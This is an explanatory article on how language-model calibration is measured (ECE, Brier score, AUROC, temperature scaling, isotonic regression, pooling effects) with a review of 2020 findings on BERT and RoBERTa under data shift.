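# Early findings that language models were poorly calibrated, and whether later models changed the picture

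## How a model's confidence is read and checked

A language model is a program trained to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token and writes a reply by choosing one token after another. When the text is a question, researchers can treat these probabilities as the model's confidence, or its estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right.

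Calibration matters to anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a model's answer or check it. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups tested the calibration of language models. Most found that the models were overconfident and that higher confidence did not reliably indicate higher accuracy. Studies of larger models from 2022 onwards had more mixed results. Comparing these results requires knowing how each group obtained a confidence figure and how it used that figure.

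### Three readings of one answer

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked T5, a language model from Google, a school science question: Oxygen and sugar are the products of (A) cell division, (B) digestion, (C) photosynthesis or (D) respiration?

One reading uses the **token probabilities** of the options. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. The model could also write any number of things that are not among the four options, so the four probabilities add up to less than 1. Dividing each by their sum fixes that:

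$$P_N(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)}{\sum_{Y'} P(Y' \mid X)}$$

Suppose the raw values for A to D are 0.06, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives normalized values of 0.12, 0.04, 0.60 and 0.24, so the model's answer is photosynthesis with confidence 0.60. T5 actually did much worse, giving respiration 1.00 and the other three options 0.00, after rounding.

Confidence is harder to read when an answer can be worded in many ways, because its probability is split among the wordings. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by labelling the answer options with letters and reading only the probability of each letter.

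The same paper from the AI company Anthropic also uses a measure of confidence called **P(True)**. After the model answers a question, the researchers show it the question again with its answer and ask whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability of "True" is the confidence. This works for questions without answer options. It also measures something slightly different, because the option probabilities only compare photosynthesis with three other answers, while P(True) concerns photosynthesis alone. If the token probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask many times and count how often the model answers "True", as *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) does.

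**Verbalized confidence** is what the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is, such as "photosynthesis, 85%". The model can also answer in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered models ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0 to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90 to 100%. The method needs only the text of the reply, so it works on commercial models whose internals are closed. However, *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) notes that the result is sensitive to the choice of prompt. The stated confidence also may not match the token probabilities, and *A Survey of Language Model Confidence Estimation and Calibration* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which the two disagreed. A finding about one measure of confidence is therefore weak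 evidence about another, even for the same model.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The left side is the share of right answers among those with confidence $p$. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because even a well-calibrated model should get one in five of its answers at 80% confidence wrong. But if only fifty of a hundred such answers are right, the model is overconfident.

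Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence, as Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) explain in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*. (The survey by Geng and colleagues swaps the two.) Confidence is monotonic if accuracy never falls as confidence rises, even if the points are off the diagonal.

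Calibration is measured on average, so a model can be well calibrated overall but overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another. Manggala and colleagues give an example with four answers, all at confidence 0.8, whose true chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The mean is 0.8, so calibration is perfect. But if the first two answers concern one topic and the last two another, a user who asks only about the first topic gets answers that are right 65% of the time, while a user who asks only about the second gets answers that are right 95% of the time.

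### Putting a number on the gap

The usual summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is a case small enough to do by hand. A model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.6 and five with confidence 0.9.

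| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points. ECE doesn't show the direction of the gap, but the diagram, or a comparison of mean confidence (0.75) with overall accuracy (0.6), shows that the model is overconfident.

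The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

For the ten answers, the RMS error is √(0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01) = √0.025, or about 0.158. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes that the RMS error can never be smaller than the ECE on the same bins, so a model will look slightly worse calibrated in a study that reports RMS error than in one that reports ECE.

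The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ of each answer and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

The ten answers have a Brier score of 0.225, where lower is better. Nguyen and O'Connor show how to split this score into two parts. One is the squared RMS calibration error, here 0.025. The other, which statisticians call refinement, is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the confidence levels, here 0.200. Refinement is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A poor Brier score may therefore come from poorly calibrated confidence or from an inability to separate good answers from bad ones, and the score alone does not show which. A good score can also mislead, because, as Kadavath and colleagues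 observe, a weak model can do well on hard problems by giving every answer a P(True) close to 0.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is that ability to separate. The standard measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name comes from a plot, but the number has a plain meaning: pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it as

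$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^+ > C^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^+ = C^-)$$

where $C^+$ is the confidence of the right answer and $C^-$ that of the wrong one. Perfect separation gives 1, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The ten-answer example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The half credit matters because ties are common when a model writes its confidence in round numbers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prints a formula without the half credit, which taken literally would give 12/24 = 0.50 for the same answers.

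Suppose a different model also gets six of the ten questions right, but gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. All ten answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0 and the model is perfectly calibrated by the definition above. But its confidence doesn't help in deciding which four answers to throw out, because all 24 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a degenerate case and reports both measures because of it. The constant model's Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.225 of the overconfident model, whose confidence carries some information about individual answers.

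A model can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. Dividing every confidence figure by a thousand makes the figures absurdly low, but it doesn't change the order of the answers or, therefore, the AUROC. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the example of a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 but whose AUROC is perfect. Milder cases occur in real tests. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a study using medical examination questions and case descriptions, Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 but an ECE of 0.331. A user could have relied on its confidence to choose which answers to review, but not as the probability that an answer was correct.

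The best measure depends on the use. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose AUROC for verbalized confidence on the grounds that models often get the scale of the numbers wrong while the order remains informative. AUROC needs a reasonable number of both right and wrong answers. The rheumatology study left it blank wherever a model had fewer than five of either, which excluded two models that made almost no mistakes on one of the examinations.

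### Temperature scaling

If a model's figures are too extreme but otherwise sensible, there is a cheap repair. A model produces a raw score $z_k$ for each option $k$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Temperature scaling divides every score by one constant $T$ first:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them apart. Jiang and colleagues applied this to question answering by using the logarithms of the candidate answers' probabilities as the scores. In the made-up photosynthesis example, $T = 2$ turns 0.12, 0.04, 0.60 and 0.24 into roughly 0.19, 0.11, 0.43 and 0.27. Photosynthesis is still the answer, but the model's confidence in it drops from 0.60 to about 0.43.

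Researchers choose the $T$ that makes the correct answers most probable on a separate set of questions with known answers. The option with the highest probability stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on image and text classifiers. For one 110-layer image network, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

The repair has limits that matter when reading studies that use it. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used for fitting resemble later ones, so a $T$ fitted on one kind of text may be wrong for another. A single constant also cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Scaling does little for discrimination either. It does not change the order of the answers by confidence when each question has two options, and although the order can shift somewhat with more options, the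 method is not designed to improve it.

### Why ECE figures from different studies may not compare

The formula for ECE leaves several choices open, and research groups have made them differently.

One choice is how to draw the bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of answers. Nguyen and O'Connor had argued for equal counts because language-processing models give so many probabilities near 0 or 1 that equal-width bins in the middle hold few cases, which makes their measured accuracies erratic. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues reported in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that when bins have equal widths, one or two crowded bins typically account for most of the ECE.

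The number of bins also affects the ECE, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives ten answers at confidence 0.81, all correct, and ten at 0.89, seven of them correct. With ten equal-width bins, all twenty answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.19 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.19. But using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which makes the accuracies noisier, and noise alone inflates the measured error. Nguyen and O'Connor called the fair choice of bin size "a major unsolved issue".

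Researchers also choose whether to score every option or only the one the model picked. Kadavath and colleagues include all options in their reliability diagrams but only the top one in their ECE. A diagram and an ECE in the same paper may therefore cover different sets of predictions. They note that scoring only the top option makes the ECE larger, as one would expect if many rejected options are wrong and have probabilities near 0, since including these easy cases lowers the average error. Nixon and colleagues point out a drawback of scoring only the top option, which is that a doctor may care a good deal about the second most likely diagnosis.

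The way calibration error is computed can reverse a ranking. Nixon and colleagues used a large set of labelled photographs to compare two versions of a correction that replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy seen in its bin. One version pooled all the labels and the other treated each label separately. By ordinary ECE, where lower is better, the pooled version scored 0.015, no correction scored 0.067, and the separate version scored 0.083. When they measured the error label by label, the separate version was best at 0.156, followed by the pooled version at 0.181 and no correction at 0.224. Comparing an ECE of 0.05 in one paper with 0.08 in another therefore gives little indication of which model is better calibrated, unless both papers used the same questions and computed the error in the same way.

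## What it means when confidence does not rise with accuracy

A model's confidence can be wrong in several ways, with different consequences for users. The model may be overconfident but still assign higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. Its confidence may be unrelated to whether an answer is right. Or, over some range, its more confident answers may be right less often. ECE can't distinguish these cases because it averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without regard to whether accuracy rises with confidence.

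### Two models with the same calibration error

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 questions, and each model's answers fall into four bins of 200. To keep the arithmetic simple, all answers in a bin have the same confidence.

| Mean confidence | Answers | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

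Each model gets 400 answers right, so both have an accuracy of 0.50. Their mean confidence is 0.65, so both are overconfident. A's gaps are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, while B's are 0, 0, 0.40 and 0.20. Both sets average 0.15, so the two models have the same ECE.

But A's accuracy rises with every step up in confidence, while B's drops from 0.55 in the second bin, where it is 55% confident, to 0.35 in the third, where it is 75% confident. AUROC partly reflects this difference. Each model has 400 × 400 = 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For A, the right answer has the higher confidence in 99,300 pairs and ties in 33,400, which gives an AUROC of 0.725. For B, the counts are 82,200 and 35,600, which gives an AUROC of 0.625.

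A model can have an AUROC of 0.625 without a reversal. Suppose model C has the same four confidence levels, with accuracies of 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. Its accuracy rises at every step, yet its overall accuracy, ECE and AUROC are the same as B's. Only the accuracy in each bin, as plotted in a reliability diagram, shows that B has a reversal and C does not.

### Choosing which answers to keep

Developers often use confidence to decide when a model should answer. They accept answers with confidence above some threshold and have the model abstain on the rest, sometimes passing those questions to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction or selective classification, and they call the share of questions answered the coverage.

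| Keep answers with confidence above | Answers kept | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 0.583 | 0.550 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 0.675 | 0.550 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.800 | 0.750 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases A's accuracy on the questions it answers from 0.583 to 0.675. The same change leaves B's accuracy at 0.55 and removes 200 of its answers, 110 of them right. A threshold of 0.9 does improve B's accuracy, but it leaves 600 of the 800 questions unanswered.

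*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such results with an ideal ranking that puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. With that ranking, a model that gets half its answers right would be 100% accurate at 50% coverage, where the user keeps only the top-ranked half. At that coverage, A is 67.5% accurate. B is 55% accurate, only slightly better than the 50% expected from keeping answers at random.

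Ranking answers well by how likely they are to be correct can greatly reduce errors when a model is allowed to abstain. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), a separately trained model scored the steps of a language model's solutions. Using these scores to abstain on 30% of the problems cut the error rate from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those still answered. Out of 100 problems, this removes about 12 of the 14 wrong answers, along with about 18 right ones. Because the scores came from the second model, the result shows that a good ranking is useful, but not that the first model's own confidence provided one.

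Comparing two models at the same confidence threshold can mislead. In *DecisionPivot* (2026), a test of models that make decisions inside larger systems, Kev 27B and JEV-27B had almost the same accuracy, 70.6% and 70.3%. Among answers with confidence of at least 0.90, Kev was right 93.8% of the time and JEV 88.9%, but 34.1% of Kev's answers passed the threshold, against 47.4% of JEV's. If both models ranked their answers equally well, JEV's extra 13.3% of answers would need to be about 76% accurate to produce these figures, which is plausible. JEV may therefore rank its answers as well as Kev does but report higher confidence. A fairer test of ranking would compare accuracy at equal coverage, using the same share of each model's most confident answers.

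### Confidence that carries no information

If a model's accuracy were 0.50 in all four confidence bins, its AUROC would be 0.5 and no confidence threshold would select more accurate answers. ChatGPT's nearly flat curve is a failure of this kind, not a reversal, because its accuracy barely changes as confidence rises.

Confidence can also be useless because it hardly varies. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an on-device language model. On factual questions, its verbalized confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and its AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than guessing. Such a model will have a large ECE whenever it makes many mistakes, but the AUROC is more informative, because lowering every confidence to 60 would shrink the ECE without helping anyone find the mistakes.

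AUROC can make stated confidence look more useful than it is in practice. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested small models and found AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, even though only 3 to 13% of replies stated anything below the top confidence. The paper argues that a deployed system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs. This slightly overstates the problem, because a system could still set aside the few answers with lower confidence, though it couldn't rank the rest.

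A complete reversal would be more useful than confidence that carries no information about accuracy, because a user who knew about the reversal could prefer the less confident answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of how models judge an author's age, has examples of both problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to state higher confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stated nearly the same confidence throughout, with a mean of 88.0 and a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The study covers one narrow task and gives no reason to expect the same reversals elsewhere, so a user would have to check for them before preferring less confident answers.

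### What recalibration can repair

A's overconfidence is easy to fix. Replacing its four confidence levels with 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80 makes it perfectly calibrated on these questions. The new levels are in the same order as the old ones, so the ranking of the answers and the AUROC of 0.725 stay the same.

No strictly increasing remapping can do this for B. Call the new confidences of the second and third bins $a$ and $b$, with $b$ greater than $a$. Their accuracies are 0.55 and 0.35, so the two gaps add up to at least

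$$(0.55 - a) + (b - 0.35) = 0.20 + (b - a),$$

which is more than 0.20. Averaged over the four equal bins, the error stays above 0.05 however carefully one chooses the numbers. More importantly, the third bin still ranks above the second and the AUROC is still 0.625.

**Isotonic regression** also fits a function that never falls, but it allows flat stretches. It goes through the confidence levels in order and, wherever accuracy drops, merges the neighbouring levels and gives them their joint accuracy, until no drops remain. B's two middle bins contain 110 and 70 right answers, so they merge at 180/400 = 0.45, and the new confidence levels are 0.35, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.75. The ECE on these questions falls to 0. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lists isotonic regression among the monotonic methods, together with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped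 curve.

Isotonic regression can create ties, which Rabanser and Papernot overlook when they write that it preserves the order and therefore leaves the accepted answers unchanged. Merging B's middle bins ties the pairs between them, and each tie gets half credit, which raises the AUROC from 0.625 to 0.65. The improvement is small because the merged confidence no longer distinguishes the 200 better answers from the 200 worse ones.

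Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its own bin, whether or not accuracy rises from bin to bin, so B's levels become 0.35, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.75. This puts the second bin above the third and raises the AUROC to 0.675. A threshold of 0.5 now keeps 400 answers, of which 65% are right, compared with 55% for the 400 most confident answers before. But the gain will carry over to new questions only if the third bin's lower accuracy was not due to chance. In practice, confidence also varies within a bin, and histogram binning discards that variation. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning lowered AUROC, while isotonic regression gave the best AUROC of the methods compared.

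Temperature scaling always preserves the order of two-option questions, and the formula shows why. If $d$ is the difference between the scores of the favoured option and its rival, confidence after scaling is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A question with a larger $d$ has higher confidence at every $T$, so two questions can never swap places. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a proof. With more options, the denominator has one term for each rival:

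$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

Now the order can depend on $T$, because lowering the temperature gives the second most likely label more influence on the confidence relative to the less likely ones. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with two images and four possible labels. The probabilities are 0.450, 0.400, 0.100 and 0.050 for the first image, and 0.400, 0.200, 0.200 and 0.200 for the second. The first image starts with the higher confidence. At $T = 0.3$, its confidence is only 0.594 because its top two labels are so close, while the second image's rises to 0.771. At $T = 3$ the first is ahead again, by 0.328 to 0.296.

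These changes are side effects, and $T$ is a single number with no information about which answers are wrong. When Rabanser and Papernot scaled the confidence of three image classifiers, the ECE improved but the distance from the ideal order hardly changed. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks brought the order closer to the ideal, because the average contains information that a single network's confidence lacks.

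In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) show that reducing a language model's calibration error can leave its confidence nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. They tested a system that finds Wikipedia passages and uses BERT, an earlier Google language model, to pick out an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions unlike those the system had trained on, about a quarter of its answers were right. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of one version from 0.410 to 0.125 by moving the confidence of every prediction into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, near the overall accuracy, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

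Si and colleagues propose a different measure, MacroCE, which averages the errors on right and wrong answers separately and gives the two averages equal weight:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\text{mean of }(1-p)\text{ over right answers} + \text{mean of }p\text{ over wrong answers}\Bigr]$$

A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, whatever that confidence is. The HotpotQA system scored 0.457 before scaling and 0.455 after. These scores mean that its confidence was, on average, only about 9 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, both before and after scaling.

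### Dips that come from small samples

An observed reversal may be a matter of chance, because the accuracy in a bin is an estimate from a limited number of answers. The standard error of the difference between two bins, a measure of how far the difference typically strays by chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n_1} + \frac{a_2(1-a_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the accuracies and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of answers. For B's middle bins, with 200 answers each, this is about 0.049. The dip of 0.20 is about 4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 answers in each bin, the standard error would be about 0.154 and the same dip only 1.3 standard errors. Two bins of 20 with the same true accuracy of 0.45 would show a dip at least that large about 13% of the time, and a diagram with ten bins has nine neighbouring pairs in which one could appear.

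*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) notes that some low-confidence bins in its diagrams have zero accuracy because they contain so few answers. These bins have little effect on the ECE, but a reader could easily mistake them for a finding about the model.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier to see how misleading small samples can be. With 200 predictions in 15 bins, the measured calibration error was systematically large even though the true error was zero. They also argue that a model trained to make the correct labels as probable as possible should, given unlimited data, have accuracy that never falls as confidence rises. They therefore consider observed dips in accuracy to be artefacts of limited data or of differences between the training and test data.

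Their measure of calibration error relies on this assumption. It increases the number of bins only while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. That is sensible if dips are only noise, but it would hide B's reversal. With two bins of 400 answers, B's accuracies are 0.45 and 0.55, which rise as expected, but the method would stop before reaching the four bins that reveal the problem.

The argument applies less well to language models answering exam questions. Roelofs and colleagues assume that test cases resemble the training data and that training rewards the correct label. A language model trained to predict text learns what people are likely to write, which may not be correct, and the test questions may not resemble its training data, so a dip of several standard errors in such a test is worth taking seriously.

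### How pooling subjects hides or creates a reversal

The curve depends on which questions are included, even when every bin has plenty of answers. Suppose models D and E each answer 200 geography questions and 200 law questions. Each accuracy in the single-subject rows is based on 100 answers.

| | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.7 | Confidence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, geography | 0.80 | 0.90 | – |
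| D, law | – | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **D, both subjects** | **0.80** | **0.60** | **0.40** |
| E, geography | – | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| E, law | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |
| **E, both subjects** | **0.40** | **0.60** | **0.80** |

D's accuracy rises with confidence in each subject but falls in the pooled results, because D is more confident in law, where it does badly. E shows the opposite pattern, with accuracy that rises with confidence in the pooled results but falls in each subject. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), Colin Blyth introduced the name in 1972, after earlier work by Edward Simpson.

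Pooling affects AUROC in the same way. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes the pooled figure as a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. For E, 37% of the pairs come from the same subject, and the right answer wins in only 43% of those, counting ties as half. In pairs from different subjects it wins 79% of the time. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.66, which looks respectable, although E's confidence is worse than guessing within each subject.

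The effect can be large in real data. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compared language models' answers over several attempts at each question. For one token-based measure of certainty, the AUROC was 0.799 when all attempts were pooled, but only 0.583 for pairs of attempts at the same question, which made up less than 1% of all pairs. The measure was good at telling easy questions from hard ones but poor at telling right from wrong attempts at the same question.

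Pooling tasks to calculate AUROC can also change which method appears best. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) reanalysed 11,019 answers from the language model Stable LM 2 12B on four tasks, using 35 measures of uncertainty. In 66 comparisons, one measure beat another on every task but lost to it when the tasks were mixed in certain proportions. The reversals disappeared when the researchers used rank alignment to put each measure's scores on a common scale across the tasks.

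They also show how large this effect can be in theory. Suppose half the answers in each of four equally large groups are right, and a measure separates right from wrong perfectly within each group but gives every answer in one group a higher score than any in the next. A quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer come from the same group, and the measure ranks all of those correctly. It does no better than guessing on the other pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, the same as B's.

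Whether pooling is a mistake depends on how the confidence scores will be used. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as its headline figure because a method can do well on it merely by ranking the easiest examples first. Knowing which subjects are hard helps a service that receives questions on every subject and can check only some of the answers, but it doesn't help a lawyer who asks only about law. Subject averages, such as those for GPT-3 on 57 exam subjects, show whether confidence is higher on easier subjects, but not whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones within a subject.

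Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found reversals hidden in this way in trained classifiers. As they raised the confidence threshold, the average accuracy of the accepted predictions rose on all five of their image and text datasets. But on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the worst-performing group, a particular combination of hair colour and gender. The results for text were less striking. When BERT classified online comments as toxic or not, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose and sometimes fell. When it judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy with half the predictions accepted rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

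### What the early papers claimed

Confidence is non-monotonic if accuracy falls at some point as confidence rises. Most of the early papers on language models claimed less than this, and the term does not seem to come from the peer-reviewed ones. Jiang and colleagues, for example, asked whether a model's probabilities are well correlated with the probability of being right, and answered "a relatively emphatic no". A weak correlation could mean a reversal like B's, a slow and steady rise like C's, or a flat curve.

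The nearest early statement in a peer-reviewed paper is probably from Jones and colleagues, who write that in some groups confidence "can actually be anticorrelated" with being correct. But their clearest example comes from photographs, and their models were classifiers that chose from a few labels, not language models writing free-form answers.

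## BERT and RoBERTa on familiar and unfamiliar text (2020)

In 2020, earlier research gave good reason to expect large language models to be overconfident. Neural networks from around 2005 had usually been well calibrated on two-option tasks, but Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer, larger ones were not. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, a 5-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for the 110-layer network mentioned earlier. Making a network deeper or wider tended to improve its accuracy but worsen its calibration.

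Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence comes from how such networks are trained, though they say they cannot claim causality. Training lowers a loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once the network gets nearly every training example right, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A larger network can become even more confident this way, and its confidence stays high on new examples, where it makes more mistakes. Guo and colleagues tested only image networks and older kinds of text classifier, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is wrong to cite them as having shown overconfidence in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models.

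Desai and Durrett tested two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, each with about 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with longer pretraining on more text. In pretraining, both models learn to fill in words hidden from a text. Fine-tuning then trains them on labelled examples of a single task. The fine-tuned models assign a probability to each possible label rather than writing an answer, and a model's confidence is the probability of the label it picks.

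### Three tasks, with a change of data in each

For each of three tasks, Desai and Durrett fine-tuned the models on one dataset, then tested them on new examples from that dataset and on a second dataset for the same task but with different text. They chose tasks where accuracy is much lower on the second dataset.

In the first task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The familiar data is SNLI, and the shifted data is MNLI, which covers several genres. In the second, the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. The familiar data is pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP), and the shifted data is pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB). In the third, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The familiar data is SWAG, and the shifted data is HellaSWAG, which exploits known weaknesses of pretrained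 models.

The table gives the ECE in percentage points, calculated with ten bins and averaged over five fine-tuning runs. DA (382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million) are older models without this kind of pretraining.

| | SNLI | MNLI (shifted) | QQP | TwitterPPDB (shifted) | SWAG | HellaSWAG (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1.02 | 8.79 | 3.37 | 9.79 | 5.98 | 40.37 |
| ESIM | 1.33 | 12.78 | 3.65 | 8.38 | 7.01 | 19.57 |
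| BERT | 2.54 | 7.03 | 2.71 | 8.51 | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| RoBERTa | 1.93 | 3.62 | 2.33 | 9.55 | 1.76 | 11.93 |
| *RoBERTa's accuracy (%)* | *91.23* | *78.79* | *91.11* | *86.72* | *82.45* | *41.68* |

BERT and RoBERTa showed little of the expected overconfidence on familiar data, where neither had an ECE above 3 points. Their ECE was higher on every shifted dataset, and highest on HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa's accuracy was about half what it was on SWAG.

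RoBERTa's confidence fell on HellaSWAG, but not by enough. Mean confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than the ECE, so RoBERTa's mean confidence was at least 80.7% on SWAG and at most 53.6% on HellaSWAG. That is a drop of at least 27 points, while accuracy fell by 41.

The HellaSWAG result also depends on which examples are in the test. Desai and Durrett split each dataset's development examples in half and used one half for the figures above. On the other half of HellaSWAG, RoBERTa had 59.03% accuracy and an ECE of 5.71, and BERT had an ECE of 2.24. With 5,021 examples in each half, RoBERTa's accuracy would typically differ by about one point between the halves if the split were random, but it differed by 17. The halves probably contain different kinds of text, so the ECE of 11.93 may not represent HellaSWAG as a whole.

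Desai and Durrett conclude that pretrained models are generally better calibrated than the older ones. This holds for two of the three shifted datasets. On MNLI, for example, RoBERTa's ECE was less than a third of ESIM's. But ESIM had the lowest ECE of the four models on TwitterPPDB, and both older models had lower ECEs than BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI. BERT also has a different design from DA and nearly 300 times as many parameters, so pretraining may not be what made the difference.

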